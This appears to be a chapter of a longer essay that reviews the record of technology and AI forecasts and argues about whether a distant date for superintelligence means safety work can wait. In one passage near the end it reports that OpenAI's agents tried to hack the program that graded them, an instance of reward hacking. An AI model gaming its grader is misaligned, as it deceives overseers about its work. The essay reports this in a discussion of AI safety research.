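People remember these forecasts because they failed. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, a typical collection, includes both the Times editorial and Wilbur's 50-year estimate. After Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* was already citing Newcomb's sentence as a blunder. Such lists leave out sceptics who turned out to be right, so readers can't tell from them how often sceptics are wrong.

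Newcomb's writings also contain two examples of scientific doubts that have held up. In his 1901 article he recalled that Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to try to make rain by setting off dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts mocked the scientists who called this absurd, but the scientists were right. In his 1906 book he dismissed a proposal for a balloon that would float once all the air had been pumped out of it. He said no known material could be light enough and still resist the pressure outside. More than a century later, nobody has flown one. He had argued against the aeroplane in much the same way, also appealing to known materials, so a reader in 1906 could hardly have told from the style of argument which denial would hold up.

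Experts have also predicted technologies that have not arrived. In August 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference in Geneva, predicted that people would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled manner within two decades. In 2026 no commercial power station runs on fusion. Fusion researchers argue, with some justification, that governments never spent what the researchers' plans assumed. The forecast was still wrong, and lack of money would be harder to blame for a missed AI forecast because AI has been well funded recently. Some ambitious forecasts were about right. In 1961 President Kennedy set the end of the decade as the deadline for a Moon landing, and NASA met it. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a 15-year plan and finished two years early.

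Newcomb warned his readers against the inference "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible." The warning is sound, though he applied it badly. It would be just as bad to infer from a few sceptics who were proved wrong that sceptics are usually wrong.

### Studies of forecasts in general

Researchers can avoid selecting anecdotes by gathering forecasts before checking which came true. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed attempts to do this in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), which covers forecasts of ten years or more. He noticed that people argue for or against such forecasting by listing a few apparent successes or failures. The systematic studies did not settle the question either, because most old forecasts are too vague to score, few state a probability, and it is rarely clear how hard the questions were. A forecaster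 who gets 80% right may have predicted mostly obvious things. Muehlhauser concluded that the record so far provides little evidence either way about how accurate long-range forecasts are.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. When Richard Albright (2002) checked the list, a panel judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) found that forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 were fairly accurate overall, and again more accurate for information technology than for technology with physical effects.

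This record shouldn't offer much comfort about AI. Computing forecasts probably did well because computers improved steadily for decades, so a forecaster who extended the trend was usually right. That is a reason to favour trend-based estimates while the trend lasts, but it is little help in predicting a capability that depends on a missing idea. Lists like Kahn and Wiener's also include only things that somebody expected. We can use them to see that experts expected too much too soon, but not to count how often something important arrived that was not on the list, which is the kind of error Yudkowsky and Russell have in mind.

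### How much an expert's "not for decades" is worth

To learn from an expert's statement, one has to know how often experts say it when the technology is near and how often when it is not. Suppose that before hearing from any expert, someone gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within five years. Suppose also that experts say "not for decades" 60% of the time when a technology is that close and 90% of the time when it isn't. After hearing them say it, her probability should be

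$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.90} \approx 0.07.$$

The statement has lowered her estimate from 10% to 7%. It could lower it to zero only if experts could never say "not for decades" about something less than five years away. The examples of Wilbur Wright and Fermi show that experts can make this mistake. This holds even though Yudkowsky chose those examples because the sceptics were wrong.

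The 60% and 90% are invented, and the real figures can't be estimated from a collection of famous failures. That would take a list of technologies chosen without regard to how the forecasts turned out, and a record of what experts said about each one at the time. If experts said "not for decades" equally often whether a technology was close or distant, their forecasts would be useless and her estimate would stay at 10%. It would rise only if experts were more likely to call a technology distant when it was close, and neither Yudkowsky nor Russell claims that. Anyone who thinks the date is near therefore needs other evidence.

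## The record of predictions about AI

People have been making predictions about AI for about 70 years, and these are more relevant to superintelligence than stories about aeroplanes and reactors. The best-known early predictions made the opposite mistake to Newcomb's and expected far too much too soon.

### Predictions that came too early

In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues gave the field its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955). They wanted ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems, though later writers sometimes joke that they planned to solve AI in a summer. That promise is too vague to count as a failed forecast, although Armstrong,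 Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) include the conference among the five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. The four were more clearly mistaken in thinking that computers were less of a limit than people's inability to program them. The systems that eventually learned to use language needed many billions of times more computation than any machine of 1955 could supply.

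In a 1957 talk, published with Allen Newell in 1958, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the four predictions. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 30 years after the deadline.

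Simon's evidence was a handful of programs. One could tell an A from an O, one proved theorems in logic, one played fair checkers, and several could play basic chess. Going from basic chess to the championship was a much bigger step than it looked. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so a program that considers every line of play must examine about $35^4$, or 1.5 million, positions to look four moves ahead, and about $3 \times 10^{15}$ to look ten ahead. Methods that worked on small problems repeatedly failed on large ones because the number of possibilities grew so quickly.

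After Deep Blue's win, the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon about the chess prediction. Simon replied that he considered the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again (Rapaport and Simon 1998). This is fair if the test is whether computers would eventually do such things, but the ten-year forecast was off by 30 years, so it failed as an estimate of lead time.

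Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early predictions, dates it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even when machines can do all of them, so Simon may have meant "any work" literally. Even so, Simon did not predict that machines would be cheaper than people at every task, which HLMI also requires. His forecast was wrong on either reading, whichever date is correct.

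In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". Three years later *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and there are good reasons to believe him. The article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said a robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

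The people who worried about superintelligence predicted no better. In 1959 I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", meaning 13 to 30 years, if people built one within a century. In 1962 he predicted the intelligence explosion for 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for the ultraintelligent machine to 1994, give or take ten years.

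These predictions came from the most quotable people in the field, who were not typical of it. Most early papers on AI gave no date for human-level machines. In Donald Michie's 1972 poll, 42% of respondents chose "more than 50 years", which meant after 2022, and only they turned out to be right. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* puts the poll's median at 50 years, the third most distant of 11 surveys. The poll offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so the median is rough, but it suggests that ordinary researchers were less excited than Simon or Minsky.

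### How disappointment led to cuts in funding

Machine translation was the first to lose funding. The US government cancelled its support after an official committee reported in 1966 that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in prospect. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical review of AI for the British government, which then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI funding at about the same time. Historians call this period the first AI winter.

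The AI winter had causes besides broken promises. Congress had told DARPA to fund research with a military purpose, which hurt basic research of every kind. Funding for neural networks largely stopped after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 proving that simple networks could not do certain things. But not everyone in the field experienced a winter. Muehlhauser quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who dates the boom years from about 1975.

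That boom was in expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists. One of them was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1984, near the peak, Drew McDermott opened a panel of senior researchers by warning of an "AI Winter" if they let expectations get too high. The market collapsed a few years later.

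Investors in the 1980s were mostly betting on useful narrow programs, though sceptics often cite both winters as proof that AI forecasts are always too early. In the collection he examined, Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts of something like HLMI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated from computer power. By then many of the older researchers had become wary of giving dates. In 1977 John McCarthy, another Dartmouth proposer, said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years".

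### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still want more radiologists. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025, to more than 400, while American regulators cleared hundreds of AI products for reading scans. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

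His correction is reasonable but incomplete. AI systems did learn to spot many conditions in images about as well as specialists. But a system that recognises one condition in one hospital's scans may do worse on scans from another hospital's machines, and radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for diagnoses. Hinton used evidence about one task to advise students about a whole occupation, and hospitals would now be short of doctors if they had followed that advice.

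### Predictions that came too late

Go has many more possible moves than chess, about 250 in a typical position, so looking ahead is harder. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top professional on equal terms. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its designers had trained neural networks to judge positions and suggest moves, so the program could ignore most of the possibilities. Coulom's guess was about eight years too late, whereas Simon's ten-year forecast for chess was 30 years too early.

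In early 2021, the best AI system scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. That summer the statistician Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict later scores. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so progress they had expected to take four years took one. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering science, law and many other subjects (57.1% forecast, 67.5% actual). However, they slightly overestimated how quickly image classifiers would learn to resist deliberately misleading pictures.

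AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students, surprised even people who had thought hard about AI. In 2021 and 2022 Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano debated whether AI would win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden progress, put it at 16% or more. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. One event can't show that either estimate was wrong, but it favours Yudkowsky's over Christiano's by at least two to one.

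### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Famous hits and misses can support almost any conclusion, so a larger collection of predictions would be more useful. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions that two researchers had gathered from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the year given a 50% chance if the predictor named one. If someone predicted only something weaker than human-level AI, or only superintelligence, he used that date unadjusted. The resulting dates ranged from a few years ahead to beyond 2100, and experts commonly differed by 50 years. But 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) fell between 16 and 25 years after they were made, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen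 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from those that had already failed.

They also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which counts against the theory.

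The finding about experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. It did have a column for how people had reached their predictions, and exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority". The "experts" were therefore largely people who had given no reasons beyond their own or someone else's authority, and the "non-experts" included AI researchers who had given an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Good appeared in both groups.

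In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but maintained that experts are poor at predicting the date. He argued that experts still disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and psychologists would expect poor judgement in a task where nobody gets feedback. His defence is good, but it supports a weaker conclusion, because experts can be unreliable and still know more than everyone else.

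Armstrong then counted the predictions again by profession. Those between 10 and 25 years ahead made up 54% of predictions by AGI researchers, 47% by futurists, 27% by other AI researchers and 13% by everybody else. He thought that the cluster still appeared in every group except the last, but the numbers of predictions are tiny. The cluster is weak among the other AI researchers, since 23% of their predictions were more than 75 years ahead.

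AI Impacts also found a flaw in comparing the whole collection of predictions with the failed ones. Suppose that in 1990 half of all predictors said ten years and half said 40. By 2012 every ten-year prediction would have failed, while the 40-year predictions could not have failed yet. Failed predictions are short because only short ones have had time to fail. If the failed predictions look like the whole collection, this suggests that newer predictions differ from older ones, not that people are repeating the old mistakes.

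The collection had problems. According to *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by the same person and entries that were not about general AI. It also added some missing predictions and ended up with 65. Muehlhauser assigns 46 of these to just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. *Forecasting AI Progress* estimates that people had made around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, so the collection includes only a small share of them.

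Even in the cleaned data, the predicted dates vary with who made the prediction. Among predictions since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who volunteer a prediction in public also tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer a survey, and AI Impacts (2015) estimates the difference at less than a decade.

A forecaster who gives AI the same chance of arriving each year will always predict the same lead time, so the cluster of predictions at around 20 years is less damning than it seems. But she should begin to doubt her estimate if AI keeps failing to arrive. A median of 20 years implies only a one in eight chance of waiting more than 60, so someone who had said "20 years" in 1956 and never changed her method would have been unlucky or wrong.

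### Forecasts with scores

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Measuring it requires many precise forecasts whose outcomes are known, and people have only recently begun to make precise ones about AI.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored 69 of a set of 111 questions. The combined Metaculus forecast narrowly beat chance, averaging 0.70 on a scale where zero means treating every allowed outcome as equally likely. Comparable questions across the site averaged 2.17. Over all 69 questions, the forecast was neither too fast nor too slow, but this was because errors in different subjects cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators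 such as technology companies' share prices. Some questions had little to do with AI progress, including several about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included superforecasters and experts on various risks. The table gives the probability each group assigned to AI doing at least as well by 2025 as it actually did.

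| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters underestimated AI progress on all four tests, and superforecasters, who had the better record on world events, underestimated it more than the experts did. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad medal was 2035, ten years too late. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes give a low probability to something that happens, and these errors are closer to one large error than to four separate ones, because a single advance in language models helps with all four tests.

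The institute's newer panel has also underestimated AI progress. On one hard coding test, its median forecast was 14%, and the observed result was 33%. In May, METR's 80% time horizon nearly reached the level the panel had forecast for the end of 2026.

Surveys of researchers have a more mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts from the first AI Impacts survey with what had happened by the time the article was published.

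| Milestone | Forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 |
| Sort much longer lists than those used in training | 2021 | 2022 |
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2020 | Not yet |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2021 | Not yet |
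| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | mid-2021 | Not yet |

The milestones that AI reached early all involve producing text or code, while those it had still not reached involve a robot or a video game. Researchers in 2016 failed to foresee which kind of system would improve, rather than simply being too cautious or too bold. Large language models were very good at some of the listed tasks and no help with others.

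Even these scores depend on who judges whether a milestone has been reached. Asterisk counts the Python milestone as reached in 2021, while 80,000 Hours thinks an AI system may have met it in 2023 and had definitely done so by 2024. Survey respondents in 2022 still expected it around 2027. If Asterisk is right, the respondents were forecasting something that had already happened. This is possible because Grace and colleagues kept every 2016 task in the later surveys, whether or not they thought AI could already do it.

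Enthusiasts have also graded their own forecasts. "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025, contains many measurable predictions on the way to superintelligence. Its authors checked those for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would happen in March 2028, and at 75%, in November 2027. These dates assume that the ratio stays constant, which is doubtful because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over research.

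The grade is respectable for such a bold scenario. Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, complained that it lacked any serious analysis of alternatives, but he conceded that it was right to predict error-prone "stumbling agents" in mid-2025. However, the first year was the easiest to predict. Benchmark scores and revenue in 2025 are weak evidence of whether AI will later transform its own development, and most of the scenario's dramatic events depend on that.

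### Why forecasters are both too slow and too fast

This record shows two patterns, both with exceptions. Since about 2021, forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. Over a much longer period, enthusiasts have expected general intelligence and practical use too soon.

Part of the explanation is that different people made these predictions. The superforecasters who doubted the Olympiad medal had no stake in AI, while Simon, Minsky and Hinton had built their careers on it. People also tend to hear from the enthusiasts, because a researcher who expects nothing dramatic for 50 years has little reason to announce it.

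Predicting benchmark results also differs from predicting when machines will do practical work. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with answers that a computer can often check, so developers can train systems on similar problems and measure every improvement. Hospitals and offices have no such score. Mistakes do more harm there, conditions change, and an employer has to reorganise the work before it can use the machine. Benchmark designers also tend to choose problems slightly beyond current systems. Forecasters who underestimated the speed of progress on benchmarks may not underestimate it on problems where nobody has made any progress.

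A single mistake can also make some predictions too late and others too early. Many early researchers believed that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, but a machine can play chess without most of the abilities that people need for everything else. Someone with this belief will predict a chess champion too late if they think human-level intelligence is distant, or predict human-level intelligence too early if they see chess programs improving. Forecasters may have made the same mistake about the Olympiad, since the systems that reached gold standard could not do most people's jobs.

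Progress on benchmarks sometimes comes with progress on practical work. Chess programs could only play chess, but the language models that do well in mathematics also write software, and companies pay for it. Nobody has a good way to estimate one kind of progress from the other. A forecaster who moves every AI date earlier because benchmarks were beaten sooner than expected, or later because Simon was wrong, is applying a correction from one kind of question to another.

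### Forecasts of superintelligence remain untested

Good's forecast of 1978 was too early, as any forecast will be if its date passes without superintelligence. Until superintelligence exists, nobody can show that a forecast was right or too late. Almost all current forecasts have dates still in the future. As Sarma and colleagues note, the field lacks the resolved forecasts that calibration requires.

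Waiting a few years will not help much in judging which forecasters to trust. Suppose one forecaster gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 1%. The first therefore thinks it 90% likely not to arrive by then, and the second 99%. If it does not arrive, a person who had trusted them equally should favor the second by only 52 to 48.

In the 2022 tournament, the institute found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risk, so trusting the most accurate short-term forecasters would not have settled the disagreement about that risk. If superintelligence does arrive in 2027, the evidence will favour the first forecaster by ten to one, but too late to help anyone decide when to start preparing.

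## Does a distant date mean the work can wait?

An expert who calls superintelligence decades away may of course be right. In the mid-2010s several well-known AI researchers thought it was, and concluded that nobody needed to work on the safety problem yet. Their argument had roughly these premises:

1. Superintelligence is decades away.
2. Nobody needs to work now on a problem that is decades away.
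3. Work done now would be useless, because nobody knows what the systems will look like.

If the date is distant, either of the other two premises would justify waiting. People often assert both at once, but each needs a different reply.

### Ng's remark and Etzioni's poll

Andrew Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu when he gave Splinter the interview *The case against killer robots* early in 2015. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said a Martian colony might be crowded and polluted in hundreds of years, and people would have to deal with it then. Evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, he said, and he did not know "how to productively work on that".

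Much of Ng's remark is about whether working on the problem now is useful, though people usually quote it as a claim about how far off the danger is. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he repeated the comparison using the word "superintelligence" and added that nobody had even landed on Mars. But his view is milder than the remark sounds, as Fortune (2016) reports that he did not object to other people forming committees to study killer robots, as long as he didn't have to join one.

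Ng's evidence for a distant date was that machines learn very differently from people. Translation programs had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than a person, so he thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Language models still need far more text than a person does, but they now translate very well, so this difference turned out to be a poor guide to how soon machines would become good translators.

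Oren Etzioni tried to settle how far off superintelligence is with a poll, described in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent 193 of its fellows a single question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

| Answer | Share | Number of people |
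|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". His article ran under the headline that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity, though he had not asked them about threats.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Bostrom, the main target of Etzioni's article, had written that his case did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and he thought other experts gave too little probability to late dates. Dafoe and Russell argued that by Etzioni's reasoning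 people should also ignore climate change. They suggested that his headline could just as well have said that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

In his published response, Etzioni defended the use of data and apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He did not defend the step from "more than 25 years" to "no threat", which is hard to justify. A fellow who gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within 25 years would still have picked "more than 25 years", and Rabi thought even Fermi's ten per cent was too high to call remote. The poll is reasonable evidence that few fellows expected superintelligence soon. The fellows were right about the first ten years, as superintelligence had not arrived by March 2026.

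### Mars, an asteroid and an email from aliens

Russell objects to Ng's comparison because no one is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies spend enormous sums on making AI more capable. He thinks a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there. Overpopulation on Mars would also worsen over decades, giving colonists time to change course, but the makers of a superintelligent machine might not have that time.

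Russell's example of an asteroid due in 2069 is a clear counterexample to the general claim that a problem 50 years away can wait. It is less useful as a picture of AI, partly because astronomers can measure an asteroid in advance. Deflecting an asteroid early also takes a smaller push, because the push has longer to act. Ignoring the details of orbits, shifting an asteroid by the radius of the Earth takes a change in speed of about 20 centimetres a second with a year to go, but only 2 centimetres a second with ten years to go. No similar physical law makes safety research easier if it starts early. AI also differs from an asteroid in that people are building it and could cancel it.

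In *Human Compatible*, Russell tells another story, which Time magazine repeats in its profile of him. A superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

The aliens are a better match for superintelligence than the asteroid because nobody knows what they are like. This uncertainty also makes the story less one-sided than Russell intends. Someone who received such an email would not know whether to build bunkers or study linguistics, and much of her first decade's work might be useless. She would still be foolish to do nothing, since she could at least try to find out more. The comparison is misleading because the aliens in the story already exist, have their own plans and will come whatever people do. AI developers can decide what to build and when,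 so they can change the date as well as prepare for it.

### Lead time against time needed

The work can safely wait only if the lead time is longer than the wait plus the time needed for the work. If $T$ is the lead time, $N$ the time needed and $s$ the number of years before anyone starts, then

$$P(\text{too late}) = P(T < s + N).$$

Nobody knows $T$ or $N$, so comparing a best guess for each can be badly misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in 5, 16, 32 or 60 years, and that the safety work is equally likely to take 10 or 25 years, whatever the arrival date. That gives eight equally likely combinations. If work starts now, it finishes too late in three of them, or 37.5%. Those are the two combinations in which superintelligence arrives in 5 years, and the one in which it arrives in 16 and the work takes 25. If work starts in ten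 years, it finishes 20 or 35 years from now, which is too late in five of the eight combinations, or 62.5%.

A defender of waiting can reply that the first ten years of work would be less productive because the systems are unknown. If those years are half as productive, they accomplish as much as five later years, and the work finishes in 15 or 30 years. If they are a quarter as productive, it finishes in 17.5 or 32.5 years. The table also includes results for a forecast with a constant 2.85% chance of arrival each year, which has a median of 24 years.

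| Plan | Work finishes in | Too late, four dates | Too late, 2.85% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 10 or 25 years | 37.5% | 38% |
| Start now, first ten years half as productive | 15 or 30 years | 37.5% | 47% |
| Start now, first ten years a quarter as productive | 17.5 or 32.5 years | 62.5% | 50% |
| Start in ten years | 20 or 35 years | 62.5% | 54% |

With only four possible dates, early work at half productivity seems as good as work at full productivity, and early work at a quarter seems to gain nothing, but both results come from using so few dates. Working at half productivity delays the finish by five years, and none of the four dates falls in that gap. Working at a quarter delays it by another two and a half years, which takes it past two of the dates. On the smooth curve, each year of delay slightly raises the chance of being too late, and even early work at a quarter of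 normal productivity makes that chance about three and a half percentage points lower than doing no early work.

Whether that is worth having depends on what it costs. Funding a few dozen researchers costs very little compared with a disaster on this scale, but a ten-year ban on AI development would be very expensive. In the example, unfinished work also counts as worthless and finishing late counts as failure. In practice, a partial solution might help, and the machines might be safe anyway.

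### Estimates of the time needed

Forecasters have produced surveys, trends and models of the lead time. There is almost nothing comparable for the time needed.

Luke Muehlhauser gave one of the few explicit estimates of how long the work would take. In December 2014, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the safety problem, he wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that a good outcome would probably take "several decades of research and coordination effort". He and Bostrom both expected human-level machines later than most AI scientists did, but they wanted to start anyway because they thought the work would take so long, which is the most direct reply to the claim that a distant problem can wait.

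Muehlhauser based his estimate of "several decades" on a comparison with climate change. He admitted that the problem might look less daunting after more AI research, or that governments might solve it as they had dealt with ozone-damaging chemicals. These are sensible concessions, but they leave the estimate with very little support. If "several" means at least three, work that began in 2014 would finish no earlier than 2044. That date falls between the median forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2023 and 2024 AI Impacts surveys, which were 2047 and 2042.

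Recent estimates are just as far apart. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even if AI does some of the safety research. The estimates differ partly because greatly reducing a risk takes less work than making it very small. Both are judgements by people close to the subject, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure progress towards a solution while researchers disagree about what a solution would be.

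Not knowing how long the safety work will take doesn't justify waiting. Someone who thinks it could take 2 years or 30 has a stronger reason to start now than someone who is sure that it will take 10 years and that the machines are 40 years away.

### Is early work wasted?

Ng's point about productivity deserves more attention than his critics usually give it, and one of its best defences comes from Ord, who worries about AI. His 2014 paper, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argues that it is hard to tell far in advance which work will be useful. Someone might spend a decade on making self-improving AI safe, then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that new tools had made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research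 done later.

At a tenth of normal productivity, starting now lowers the chance of being too late by little more than one percentage point on the smooth curve above. If that were the only kind of early work, Ng would have had a good case. But Ord lists several kinds that are worth more when people do them early:

- Course setting, which means working out what to aim for. A correction saves more effort the sooner someone makes it.
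- Self-improvement, such as training people, who then have longer to use their skills.
- Growth. He thought an hour spent persuading others to join could produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Work with serial depth, in which each stage has to follow the one before, like the storeys of a skyscraper. More people can't speed this up much. Ord was least sure about this one, because the examples he knew from business involved only a couple of years.

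He also allowed for some early technical research, to find out whether the risk was credible and to make the subject respectable enough for other academics to join. He advised spending about ten years mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, then moving towards specific research, which put the shift in about 2024.

The safety research of the 2010s is a partial test of whether early work helps. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his own work on AI's risks to 2016. That year he and several colleagues published a list of concrete safety problems, including that a system might score well without doing the job. Ten years later, in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program that graded them. The researchers had described the right problem with very different systems in mind, but their description did not prevent it.

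Some early methods also carried over to later systems. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked better. Companies later used the same approach to train language models to follow instructions. By contrast, MIRI spent much of the 2010s on the mathematics of idealised reasoners, and developers use little of it to train or control today's models. MIRI has since moved its main effort from technical research to arguing for a halt to frontier AI development.

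These examples can't establish what share of the early work was useful, since other examples could make the decade look better or worse. But they do count against the claim that work on unknown systems is always useless. Safety research can reduce the time needed to solve the safety problem, but it can also shorten the lead time, which Ord's essay does not discuss. Learning from human preferences, for example, helped turn language models into popular products, which brought in money and probably brought more capable machines closer.

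The worked example also leaves out how the usefulness of early research depends on the date. If superintelligence arrives in five years, it will probably resemble today's systems, so research on today's systems will probably apply to it. If it arrives in 60 years, much of that research may be useless, but there will be time to do more. Early research is therefore most likely to be useful if superintelligence arrives soon, which is also when people will need it most. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody should be sure of the date, and that people who work on AI's risks should plan a portfolio of work together. Each researcher can then do the work that suits the date they expect.

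Pausing AI development too soon does much more harm than starting safety research too soon. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal to stop training large models made little sense, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models at that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His view is close to Ng's, but applied to a later date. Amodei was already doing safety research seven years before the proposal. That is consistent with rejecting a pause, because a few researchers can work on a problem without making everyone else wait.

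Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for several possible futures and agreeing in advance on what evidence would change the plan, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. This is better than waiting for a consensus about the date, but the evidence could come very late. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude already led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026. If superintelligence followed soon after, there would be little time for work that had not already begun.

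A newer suggestion is that people could put off most of the challenges of superintelligence until they have a superintelligence to solve them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers this objection but excludes alignment, or getting the machine to do what people want, which people would have to solve first.

### Buying more lead time

By 2026 most forecasts had moved earlier, and far fewer people could assume a distant date. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters expect AGI within four years, which may not leave enough time for much of the preparation the RAND team describes. They call this "an argument for urgency".

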